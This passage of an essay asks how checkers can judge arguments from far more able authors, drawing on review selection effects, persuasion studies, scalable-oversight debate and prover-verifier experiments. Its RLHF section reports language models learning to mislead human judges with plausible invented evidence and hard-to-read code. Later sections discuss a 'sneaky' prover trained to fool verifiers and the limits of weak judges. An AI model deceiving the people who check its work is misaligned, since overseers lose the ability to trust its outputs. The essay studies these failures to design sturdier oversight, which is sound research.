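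This kind of selection can destroy the value of the check. Suppose the same checkers pass 80 per cent of sound arguments. If everyone submits whatever they have written, sound arguments pass 16 times as often as unsound ones. If people with unsound arguments choose perfectly from 100 drafts, and people with sound ones submit their only draft, the ratio falls to about 0.8. An argument that passes is then slightly less likely to be sound than an unchecked one. If people with sound arguments choose just as carefully, the ratio is about 1.

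The arithmetic is the same for an author who discards drafts in private before submitting one as for an author who resubmits a rejected argument to fresh checkers, but the private method is harder to prevent. Whoever runs the check can't count the discarded drafts, and so will record one submission and one pass.

Real drafts are seldom as varied as the calculation assumes. If all 100 share one flaw, and a checker who spots it in one draft would spot it in any of them, the other 99 don't help the author. The calculation is more realistic for a more able author, because she can think of more genuinely different arguments for the same conclusion and is likely to be better at predicting what other people will notice.

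The prediction doesn't have to be deliberate. Suppose an author who believes her conclusion shows her drafts to a colleague, one after another, and submits the first that convinces him. All of them are flawed. As an invented example, say the colleague accepts 60 per cent of the drafts that the checkers would wrongly pass and 5 per cent of those they would reject. The chance that the draft she submits will pass is then

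$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.39$$

That is nearly eight times the chance for a draft picked at random. The author has not tried to mislead anyone, and would say that she had listened to criticism. Often she would be right, since a colleague's objection may lead her to repair the flaw or abandon the conclusion. But the colleague can be misled when she instead offers another argument for the same conclusion and he happens to miss its flaw.

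A partial remedy is to require authors to submit their discarded drafts, along with the objections that led them to discard each one. Checkers could then see how many arguments the author had tried and whether an old objection still applied to the new version. But a very able researcher may reject most of her drafts in her head, leaving no record.

### Training on human approval

AI companies make a similar selection on a large scale when they train systems on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the system so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, training will favour whatever made those answers convincing, even though nobody asks the system to mislead anyone.

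Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small language models. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer. They also paid 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

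After training, the judges approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the reading task, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in another, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. In the first version of the reading task, 58.5 per cent of all the judges' verdicts were wrong after training, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two available answers.

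The trained models supported their wrong answers about the passages with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

Later work casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The model that scored the answers during training was not given the passages at all. When they repeated one version of the training with the full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent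 and the apparent effect vanished. They didn't rerun the human judgements or retrain the programming models, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They also don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The study is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading systems, but its flaws make it resemble a situation an enhanced researcher might face. A system that can't see the passage can't learn to answer correctly, so training can only make its answers more convincing. The researcher might be in a similar position if her colleagues rewarded proposals that looked good and the alignment problem was too hard for her to solve. Even this comparison is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance but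 didn't fall as training went on, and nobody tested whether its arguments would have fooled people.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from another model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs in their own study. Methods for catching planned deception may therefore do little to catch unintended errors.

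### Choosing the story that fits the data

An author can also mislead people by choosing how to interpret data they already have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. He starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

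In fact, the entrepreneur has had the same chance of success every time. The investor's estimate of that chance after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts should be $(s+1)/(n+2)$, given his starting point. Three successes in five attempts give 4/7, or 57 per cent. But the entrepreneur tells him that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Three successes in three attempts give 4/5, or 80 per cent.

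The investor decides between the stories by asking how probable each makes the actual record. If $\theta$ is the success rate, the true story gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

and the false story, with separate rates before and after the change, gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 8.3\%$$

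The false story fits five times as well, so an investor who goes by fit will believe it.

The numbers would be the same if an AI system failed two safety tests and then passed three, and its developer argued that a training change after the second test had fixed the problem. A checker who started from the premise that only the last three tests count would also get 80 per cent. If he then compared that premise with its rival, he would find that the premise fitted the results better. The developer could believe it too, having looked in good faith for the best explanation.

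The argument misleads because the developer chose where to put the change after seeing the results. The change could have come at any of four points between the five tests. If the checker gives each point equal weight, the results have a probability of 3.8 per cent given a change somewhere. That is 2.3 times their probability if nothing changed, down from five times for the point the developer chose. If he also knows that only one training change in ten makes any difference, the odds are still about four to one that nothing changed. He needs that background knowledge to resist the false story, and he may not have it for a new kind of AI system.

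Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge a story they hear but can't invent one. They also assume that receivers have no prior view about which stories are likely and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to pick a story after seeing the data. The main results broadly hold when receivers average over several stories or are wary of biased persuaders. The assumption that receivers can't invent their own stories would be extreme for trained alignment researchers in their own field, but much less so for people checking the work of someone whose ideas are beyond them.

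The data limit what a persuader can achieve. A story that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, which gives people little reason to change their minds. One successful free throw can't convince anyone that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders have the most freedom when the data look random under the true story, because they then have more accidental patterns to explain. More data of this kind may not reduce that freedom, because a longer record has more points at which a persuader can claim that something changed.

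Checkers can protect themselves by asking the author to write down her interpretation before anyone runs the tests. If the tests are already over, the checkers can run new ones, though a single further pass would be only 1.4 times as likely under the 80 per cent interpretation as under the 57 per cent one. For claims about a superintelligence, there may be no safe test to run.

### Checking only part of the argument

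So far the checker has had time to examine everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what a listener should do when he can check only part of what he hears. In their main model, a speaker wants the listener to accept a request, and whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, and the listener knows only how likely each combination is. The speaker can say anything, and the listener can then check at most one fact. The listener announces his rule in advance and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, knowing that the speaker will say whatever makes acceptance most likely.

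One of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples is a job applicant who has worked for two employers. The new employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both jobs, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. Of three possible applicants, one did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, whatever rule the new employer uses, the chances of a mistake about each of the three add up to at least 1.

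At least one of the three applicants must get the wrong decision. The applicant who did well in both jobs says whatever gives him the best chance, and the other two can say the same thing. If the new employer rejects him, that is a mistake. If the employer accepts him after checking one of the jobs, the applicant who did well only in that job would also be accepted. If the employer accepts him without checking either job, both of the others would be accepted too.

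With two facts, the listener never needs more randomness than a fair coin toss, and the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. One simple rule that is often best is to hear the speaker's claims about both facts, then toss a coin to decide which to check. Under this rule, the listener always hires the applicant who did well in both jobs and hires each of the other two half the time, so the pass-rate ratio is 2.

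A listener can sometimes judge more accurately by letting the speaker choose what evidence to show, even if the speaker wants to be accepted regardless of the facts, provided that the listener sets the right standard for that evidence. Suppose there are two facts, each scored between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The listener should accept if the scores add up to at least 1, but he can check only one of them. If he chooses which score to check without the speaker's help, he is wrong at least a quarter of the time. If he lets the speaker choose and accepts any score of at least two thirds, he is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no rule does better.

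Under a fully applied legibility requirement, checkers rebuild every step, so steps go unchecked only if the checkers run out of time. They may well run out of time on an original argument about alignment. Suppose an argument has forty steps, one of which is fatally wrong, and the checkers can examine ten properly. If they choose the ten at random and never miss a flaw in a step they examine, the argument passes 75 per cent of the time. Even if every sound argument passes, a sound argument is only 1.33 times as likely to pass as this flawed one.

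If the author knows in advance which ten steps the checkers will examine, she can put any weakness elsewhere, and the ratio may fall to 1. Checkers should therefore choose the steps only after she has committed to the whole argument. If their choices are predictable, even a sincere author might produce the same result by accident. For example, if checkers always look at the mathematics and never at the choice of definitions, drafts with bad mathematics will fail, and the flawed drafts that survive will have their flaws in the definitions.

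### Arguers who make more claims than anyone can check

AI systems can overwhelm a listener's ability to check claims just by writing quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in text conversations about British political issues. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than members of the public.

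In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but were not significantly more persuasive than before. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI's average.

When the experimenters made the AI systems write at human length and speed, the systems lost their advantage over the debaters who had practised. Normally the systems replied with 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, an AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 combinations of experiment and persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate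 claims accounted for 75 per cent.

Listeners could also barely tell who was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied. Listeners associated inaccurate claims with learning a lot just as strongly as they did accurate ones.

These results suggest that checkers could easily remove the advantage that comes from speed by requiring a written argument of limited length and reading it at their own pace. A length limit would do less against an enhanced researcher than against an AI, because a person cannot produce arguments as fast and would gain more from choosing the right ten claims than from making forty.

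### From opinions and donations to technical arguments

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting a checker to accept a false technical argument. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a person who moves 5 points towards a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no duty to find errors, and their conversations lasted about 14 minutes. A checker has to give a verdict, and he would not approve an argument that raised his confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent.

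The same goes for another of the experiments, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Someone can give a few more pence because a conversation was moving, without having accepted any false claim, whereas a checker's approval is supposed to depend on the argument alone.

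Waiting also helps the checker. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A checker who returned to an argument after a few months might find it less impressive too. But a belief he had rebuilt for himself might last longer than an impression from a conversation.

Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little to 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. Both groups came from the general public, so the comparison is weak evidence about specialists who can derive a result or design a test for themselves.

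Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to checking because the judges had to decide whether an answer was correct. But they had only a few minutes, and the training had serious flaws. None of these experiments gave trained specialists months to examine an argument by someone much more able.

The selection calculation depends much less on who is checking. It applies even to trained specialists with a year to spare, as long as they sometimes miss a fatal flaw and the author, or the colleagues who read her drafts, can often tell which arguments will get past them. Better checkers force her to write more drafts. If they miss 1 per cent of flaws instead of 5, she needs about 460 different flawed drafts, rather than 90, for a 99 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

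## When sound arguments have the advantage

An author can choose which draft to submit, but not whether its reasoning works. A sound argument passes every fair test, while an unsound one has at least one weak point that the right test will expose. How much this helps sound arguments depends on how often checkers find the right test, which the pass-rate ratio measures.

### How much a pass is worth

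Earlier examples assumed that one proposal in five was sound. Enhanced researchers might do much better, so suppose that 80 per cent of their arguments are sound. If 70 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of unsound ones pass, the ratio is 3.5, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 93\%$$

Now suppose the authors argue so skilfully that 60 per cent of unsound arguments pass. The ratio falls to about 1.17, and an argument that passes is 82 per cent likely to be sound. That is only two percentage points higher than the checkers could have assumed without reading anything.

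An institution could easily miss the problem. If it found after some years that 82 per cent of approved arguments had held up, it might credit the checkers. The problem would become obvious only if the researchers moved to a harder subject and made more mistakes. If 20 per cent of submissions were sound, 47 per cent of approved arguments would be sound at a ratio of 3.5, but only 23 per cent at a ratio of 1.17.

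Even the better check is too weak for an irreversible decision. Going from 80 to 99 per cent confidence means going from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, which takes a ratio of about 25. A rejection also proves little, because an argument that fails the better check is still 60 per cent likely to be sound. Most submissions are sound, and the check rejects 30 per cent of those.

### Four conditions for a demonstrable answer

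The ratio should be highest for questions where a person who is right can show others that she is. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis described such questions in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). They called an answer *demonstrable* when four conditions hold:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
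2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who can't solve the problem know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

The third condition is easier for people to meet than a legibility requirement. Someone who could never finish a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute or two. Similarly, checkers may be able to recognise a correct argument that they could not have rebuilt, but a legibility requirement would make them reject it.

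### Experiments with puzzles

When the conditions hold, groups tend to follow a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins", in which a single member who has understood the problem convinces everyone else. This may happen because the others follow the argument, or because people who are right tend to be more confident and the others defer to them.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two. In their first experiment, students in Paris solved short problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Each student then read an argument from an earlier participant, printed on paper so it carried no tone of voice. Students who were wrong and read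 an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

Another puzzle was harder. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and the confident ones were no less likely to change. When the experimenters altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became correct, the same argument persuaded only one person in 26. People were therefore responding to the argument's logic rather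 than its wording.

The effect was stronger in groups. Students in Neuchâtel tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups analyzed, at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of those 11, one person had persuaded everyone else, and in four the most confident member had started out wrong. Discussion seems to be essential. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) found that a counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

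Confidence still matters on some problems. Trouche and colleagues gave groups of ten-year-olds a puzzle about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10 because buying the stamp back seems to cancel the first profit. Children who had the right answer persuaded their groups in only 8 of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. They could show their own calculation but may have found it hard to explain the mistake in the wrong one. A checker who senses that an enhanced researcher's argument is wrong may also struggle to explain why.

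In an older study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, discussion made people's answers worse. The problem required distinguishing how fast a point on a turning object travels from how fast the object turns, which the 13-year-olds had probably never learned to do. Trouche and colleagues suggest that without the right concepts, people can have sensible arguments for the wrong answer. Enhanced researchers would presumably introduce many concepts new to their checkers, so their situation may be closer to this exception than to the puzzles where the correct answer prevailed.

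The figure of none in 35 is also less reassuring than it looks, because all of those students had already found the right answer, which made it much easier to see that an argument for a different answer was unsound. A checker reading an unsound alignment argument usually has no right answer to compare it with. On the Linda puzzle, 166 of the 185 people in the main analysis had accepted an unsound argument of their own before they read anyone else's. In Neuchâtel, only three of the 11 groups where nobody had solved the puzzle before the discussion found the answer by discussing it.

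### Other people's arguments and one's own

Hugo Mercier, one of the experimenters, and Dan Sperber explain such results with the theory that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to avoid being wrongly persuaded. Someone trying to persuade can start with whatever argument comes to mind and improve it if others object, while listeners have good reason to be more careful. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, they said that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. Mercier concluded in his review of the evidence that reasoning gives better results when people disagree more, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments.

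An experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche et al., 2016) supports this asymmetry. People solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments, then judged arguments they believed were other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. They were more likely to reject their own argument when its answer was wrong, so they had become more accurate as well as more critical.

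This helps a legibility requirement at the start, when the checker reads someone else's argument. But the rule then requires him to rebuild it, and by the end he may judge the result as leniently as anything else he has written. One simple remedy would be for each checker to write out his reconstruction and give it to another checker, who doesn't know whose it is and has not yet tried to build her own.

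But Mercier and Sperber's theory is mostly about motivation, and a motivated listener still needs to understand the argument. The members of a group also need to disagree. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that discussion seems to help when people share an incentive to get the answer right but hold different views. A panel of checkers who all hope an alignment proposal works would share that incentive but wouldn't disagree.

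### Which alignment questions have demonstrable answers

Some questions about AI safety meet all four conditions. One is whether the earlier safety argument was right to multiply the two monitors' miss rates. Everyone accepts probability theory as the way to decide, and the question contains all the information needed. Anyone who thinks the argument was right will probably change their mind when asked to imagine two identical monitors, which takes a minute. Even an extremely clever and charming author would find it hard to defend the multiplication after that.

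Researchers disagree about how to judge whether a superintelligence that behaved well in every test would keep behaving well once nobody could stop it. Some reason from theories about goals, and others from how today's models behave. They also lack the most important information, because nobody has observed such a system. An enhanced researcher can't overcome these problems unless she finds a better theory or a new kind of evidence. If she develops a theory, the checkers will have to learn it from her before they can judge whether she has used it correctly.

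Many questions fall between these two. Once researchers agree on a test, they can demonstrate whether a training method makes current models lie less often, but not whether it will work on much stronger models. Many of the disagreements in the *TASTE* study seem to have been about questions like the latter, which are harder to settle.

A full alignment argument is likely to contain both kinds of step, so its pass-rate ratio depends on where the flaws are. Checkers who are good at probability will catch the multiplication error, but an enhanced researcher will probably have caught it first. The flaws that reach the checkers will mostly be in steps that nobody can demonstrate.

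### Arguers far cleverer than their listeners

Even for a question that is demonstrable in principle, the third condition can fail when the ability gap is wide, because the checkers may not recognise a correct solution. It isn't obvious whether this makes them too easy or too hard to persuade.

The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps, taking in a message and then yielding to it. More intelligent people are better at the first step but less inclined to yield, so intelligence could make a person either more or less persuadable overall. In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of earlier studies and found that people of lower intelligence were more easily influenced. This suggests that a checker who is less able relative to the task will give way more readily. But the paper compared how much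 people were influenced, and the ratio would not fall if sound and unsound arguments alike had more influence.

The messages in such experiments are also usually easy to follow. When they aren't, a very clever speaker may lose her audience. In a mathematical model Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985, a person gains influence by being more intelligent than the others in a group, but loses it if she is so far ahead that they can't follow her. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a version of the model in which influence peaks at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

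Researchers gave intelligence tests to mid-level managers in multinational companies and asked other people how they saw the managers' leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence, peaked at an IQ of about 120 and then fell. According to The Psychologist, higher intelligence was clearly linked to less effective leadership styles beyond an IQ of 128. The gap in intelligence between leaders and the people they lead seems to matter more than the leader's own score, since the University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* says that very clever people can still seem effective if they lead people who are almost as clever.

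If an enhanced researcher's checkers were as able as she would have been without enhancement, her IQ would be 30 to 50 points above theirs, well past the predicted peak. She might therefore be less persuasive than someone with a smaller enhancement. However, the study measured how people rated their managers, which is very different from judging an argument. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* points out that groups with smarter leaders do better by objective measures. Few managers have IQs close to those of enhanced researchers, and someone with much more empathy as well as intelligence might learn to speak at her listeners' level.

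Being hard to follow doesn't protect checkers as much as one might expect. Let $c$ be the chance that a checker can follow an argument and $a$ the chance that he accepts it once he has followed it. If he rejects everything he can't follow, the pass-rate ratio is

$$R = \frac{c_{\text{sound}} \times a_{\text{sound}}}{c_{\text{unsound}} \times a_{\text{unsound}}}$$

Suppose he accepts 80 per cent of the sound arguments he follows and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. If both kinds are equally hard to follow, the two values of $c$ cancel and the ratio is 4, whether he can follow nearly all of the arguments or only one in ten. A wider gap then makes him reject more good work but doesn't change how reliable his approval is.

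But a researcher whose audience often can't follow her will simplify, and Nguyen's argument about clarity suggests that false accounts are easier to simplify. If checkers can follow 80 per cent of unsound arguments but only 40 per cent of sound ones, the ratio drops from 4 to 2, even though they judge the arguments they follow just as accurately as before.

### Weak judges and stronger debaters

With AI models, researchers can vary the ability of arguers and judges separately on questions with known answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with several games, including a debate. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge that could not see the source material picked a winner. The debates used 20 questions from each of four standard sets.

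They gave every model separate Elo scores for debating and judging, on the same kind of scale that DeepMind used for AlphaGo. If the judge's score is $E_J$ and the debater's is $E_D$, the chance that the judge picks the right side is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

The right side passes with probability $p$ and the wrong side with probability $1 - p$, so the pass-rate ratio is $p/(1-p)$, which simplifies to $10^{(E_J - E_D)/400}$. If the judge is 200 points ahead, the ratio is about 3.2. If the scores are equal, the ratio is 1 and the judge does no better than chance.

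Engels and colleagues then asked how these scores depend on a model's general ability, $g$. They proposed a curve with two flat parts and a slope between them:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a player is too weak for extra general ability to improve their skill at the game, like a toddler at chess. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The fitted curve leaves out either flat part when the data for a game don't justify it.

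Checkers would be best off if skill at persuading levelled off early while skill at judging kept rising. The debates came close to this. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On the fourth, BoolQ, neither score changed much.

This is weaker evidence about a researcher arguing alone. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' scores to stay flat because debate is adversarial, presumably because a stronger model is better at arguing both the right side and the wrong one. But an enhanced researcher who submits a false argument doesn't also submit an equally good case against it.

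Their estimate for a large gap is also discouraging. They considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. They estimated that, with the best chain, debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time across a gap of 400 points in general ability. A single judge could do no better, so its pass-rate ratio would be at most about 1.07.

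The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines and assume the lines never flattened. They measured general ability by a public ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer, and its points cannot be converted into IQ points. Still, the study suggests a clear question to ask about enhancement, which is whether another 10 IQ points would add more to a person's skill at persuading checkers or to a checker's skill at catching her.

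### Training a stronger model to be checkable

The author's habits can affect the ratio too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train a strong language model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. They used school arithmetic problems, which AI models mastered long ago, but the experiment was informative even with easy problems.

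They wanted the checking model, the *verifier*, to accept correct solutions (*completeness*) and reject incorrect ones (*soundness*), which correspond to the top and bottom of the pass-rate ratio. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The stronger model, the *prover*, practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.
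3. The experimenters added the new solutions to the training data and trained the verifier again.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. When the prover was trained for checkability instead, the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as those it had written before any of this training. It also solved considerably more problems than it had at first, but fewer than the version trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*.

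The contractors had taken no part in the training, so the benefit of writing for a weak machine extended to people. The main test involved 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements, but it didn't include solutions from the sneaky role, which matter most for the ratio's denominator.

The sneaky role automates what an author does by keeping only the drafts that pass, but only a small pilot study tested people on its solutions. As training went on, the errors became subtler and the pilot's ten contractors caught fewer of them. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If the result is real, the same training that produced clearer correct solutions also produced more convincing false ones.

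The size of the gap between the two models mattered as well. Training worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with padding. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the task, while a prover very like its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes, though they say better settings might have helped. Enhanced researchers could pose both problems, because they would be far more able than their checkers but have the same kind of brain.

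A more basic limitation is that the training needed problems with known answers. Alignment researchers would have to practise on solved problems and hope that the habit of writing checkable arguments carried over to unsolved ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, 2024) later studied verifiers that question one or more provers over several rounds, which is closer to how a checker would deal with an author.

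Kirchner and colleagues also think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggest letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the solution so that people can check it. An enhanced researcher could similarly follow her taste while she works and write the checkable argument afterwards.

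Writing for checkers may be worthwhile even if some tax remains. In the earlier case, 80 per cent of submissions are sound and skilful arguing gets 60 per cent of the unsound ones through. Suppose that writing for checkers reduces the share of sound submissions to 70 per cent but also cuts the pass rate for unsound ones to 20 per cent, while sound ones still pass 70 per cent of the time. An argument that passes is then 89 per cent likely to be sound, up from 82 per cent, even though the researchers make more mistakes.

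## Equally capable critics and errors nobody can locate

An enhanced researcher may be too clever for her checkers, but not for another enhanced researcher. An institution could therefore appoint a second one to attack her argument and ask the checkers only to judge between the two. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the idea with Robert Moses, who gained enormous power in New York without holding elected office. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him more power than the legislators who voted for them realised. An equally skilled lawyer on the other side could have pointed the phrases out.

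### How one exposed error can settle a long dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game for training AI systems. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

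Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters never discuss the beaches or the price of hotels. Each debater raises the strongest objection available, so if Alice's best objection to Bali fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. Nobody can examine every possible continuation of a position, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about who was ahead, and a novice can count the final score.

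The same approach can shorten a long argument. Suppose an author presents a calculation with 1,000 steps and a critic says the result is wrong. The author states her result after step 500, and the critic says which half contains the error. She then states her result at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. A calculation with a million steps would take twenty rounds.

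Debate demands much less of checkers than a legibility requirement does, because they can verify a conclusion without rebuilding the argument or understanding most of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow it down to whether one statement about a "free functor" follows from three others they both accept. A judge with basic mathematical knowledge could settle that without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this kind of judging, and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at it.

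They also proved a result about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is a computer program that has to finish in a reasonable time (formally, its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question). With a single arguer who offers a solution, the program can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. One such problem is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

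The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. They warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They add that the debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

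*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first successful test of debate with realistic questions. The researchers recruited mostly competitive debaters from New York University. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a hard question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only short quotations from it that the debaters chose. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

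Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with a single adviser. If judges using debate accept right answers 84 per cent of the time and wrong ones 16 per cent, they are about 5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, compared with about 3 times with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the errors with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 per cent of the errors with debate, the honest debater had missed a good argument or quotation. They concluded that more skilful arguers should make debate more accurate and single advisers more dangerous. But debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing.

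*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with more carefully tuned AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent with no help. In a separate test with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it. If the same holds for people, an institution that employs very able arguers should always use them in opposing pairs.

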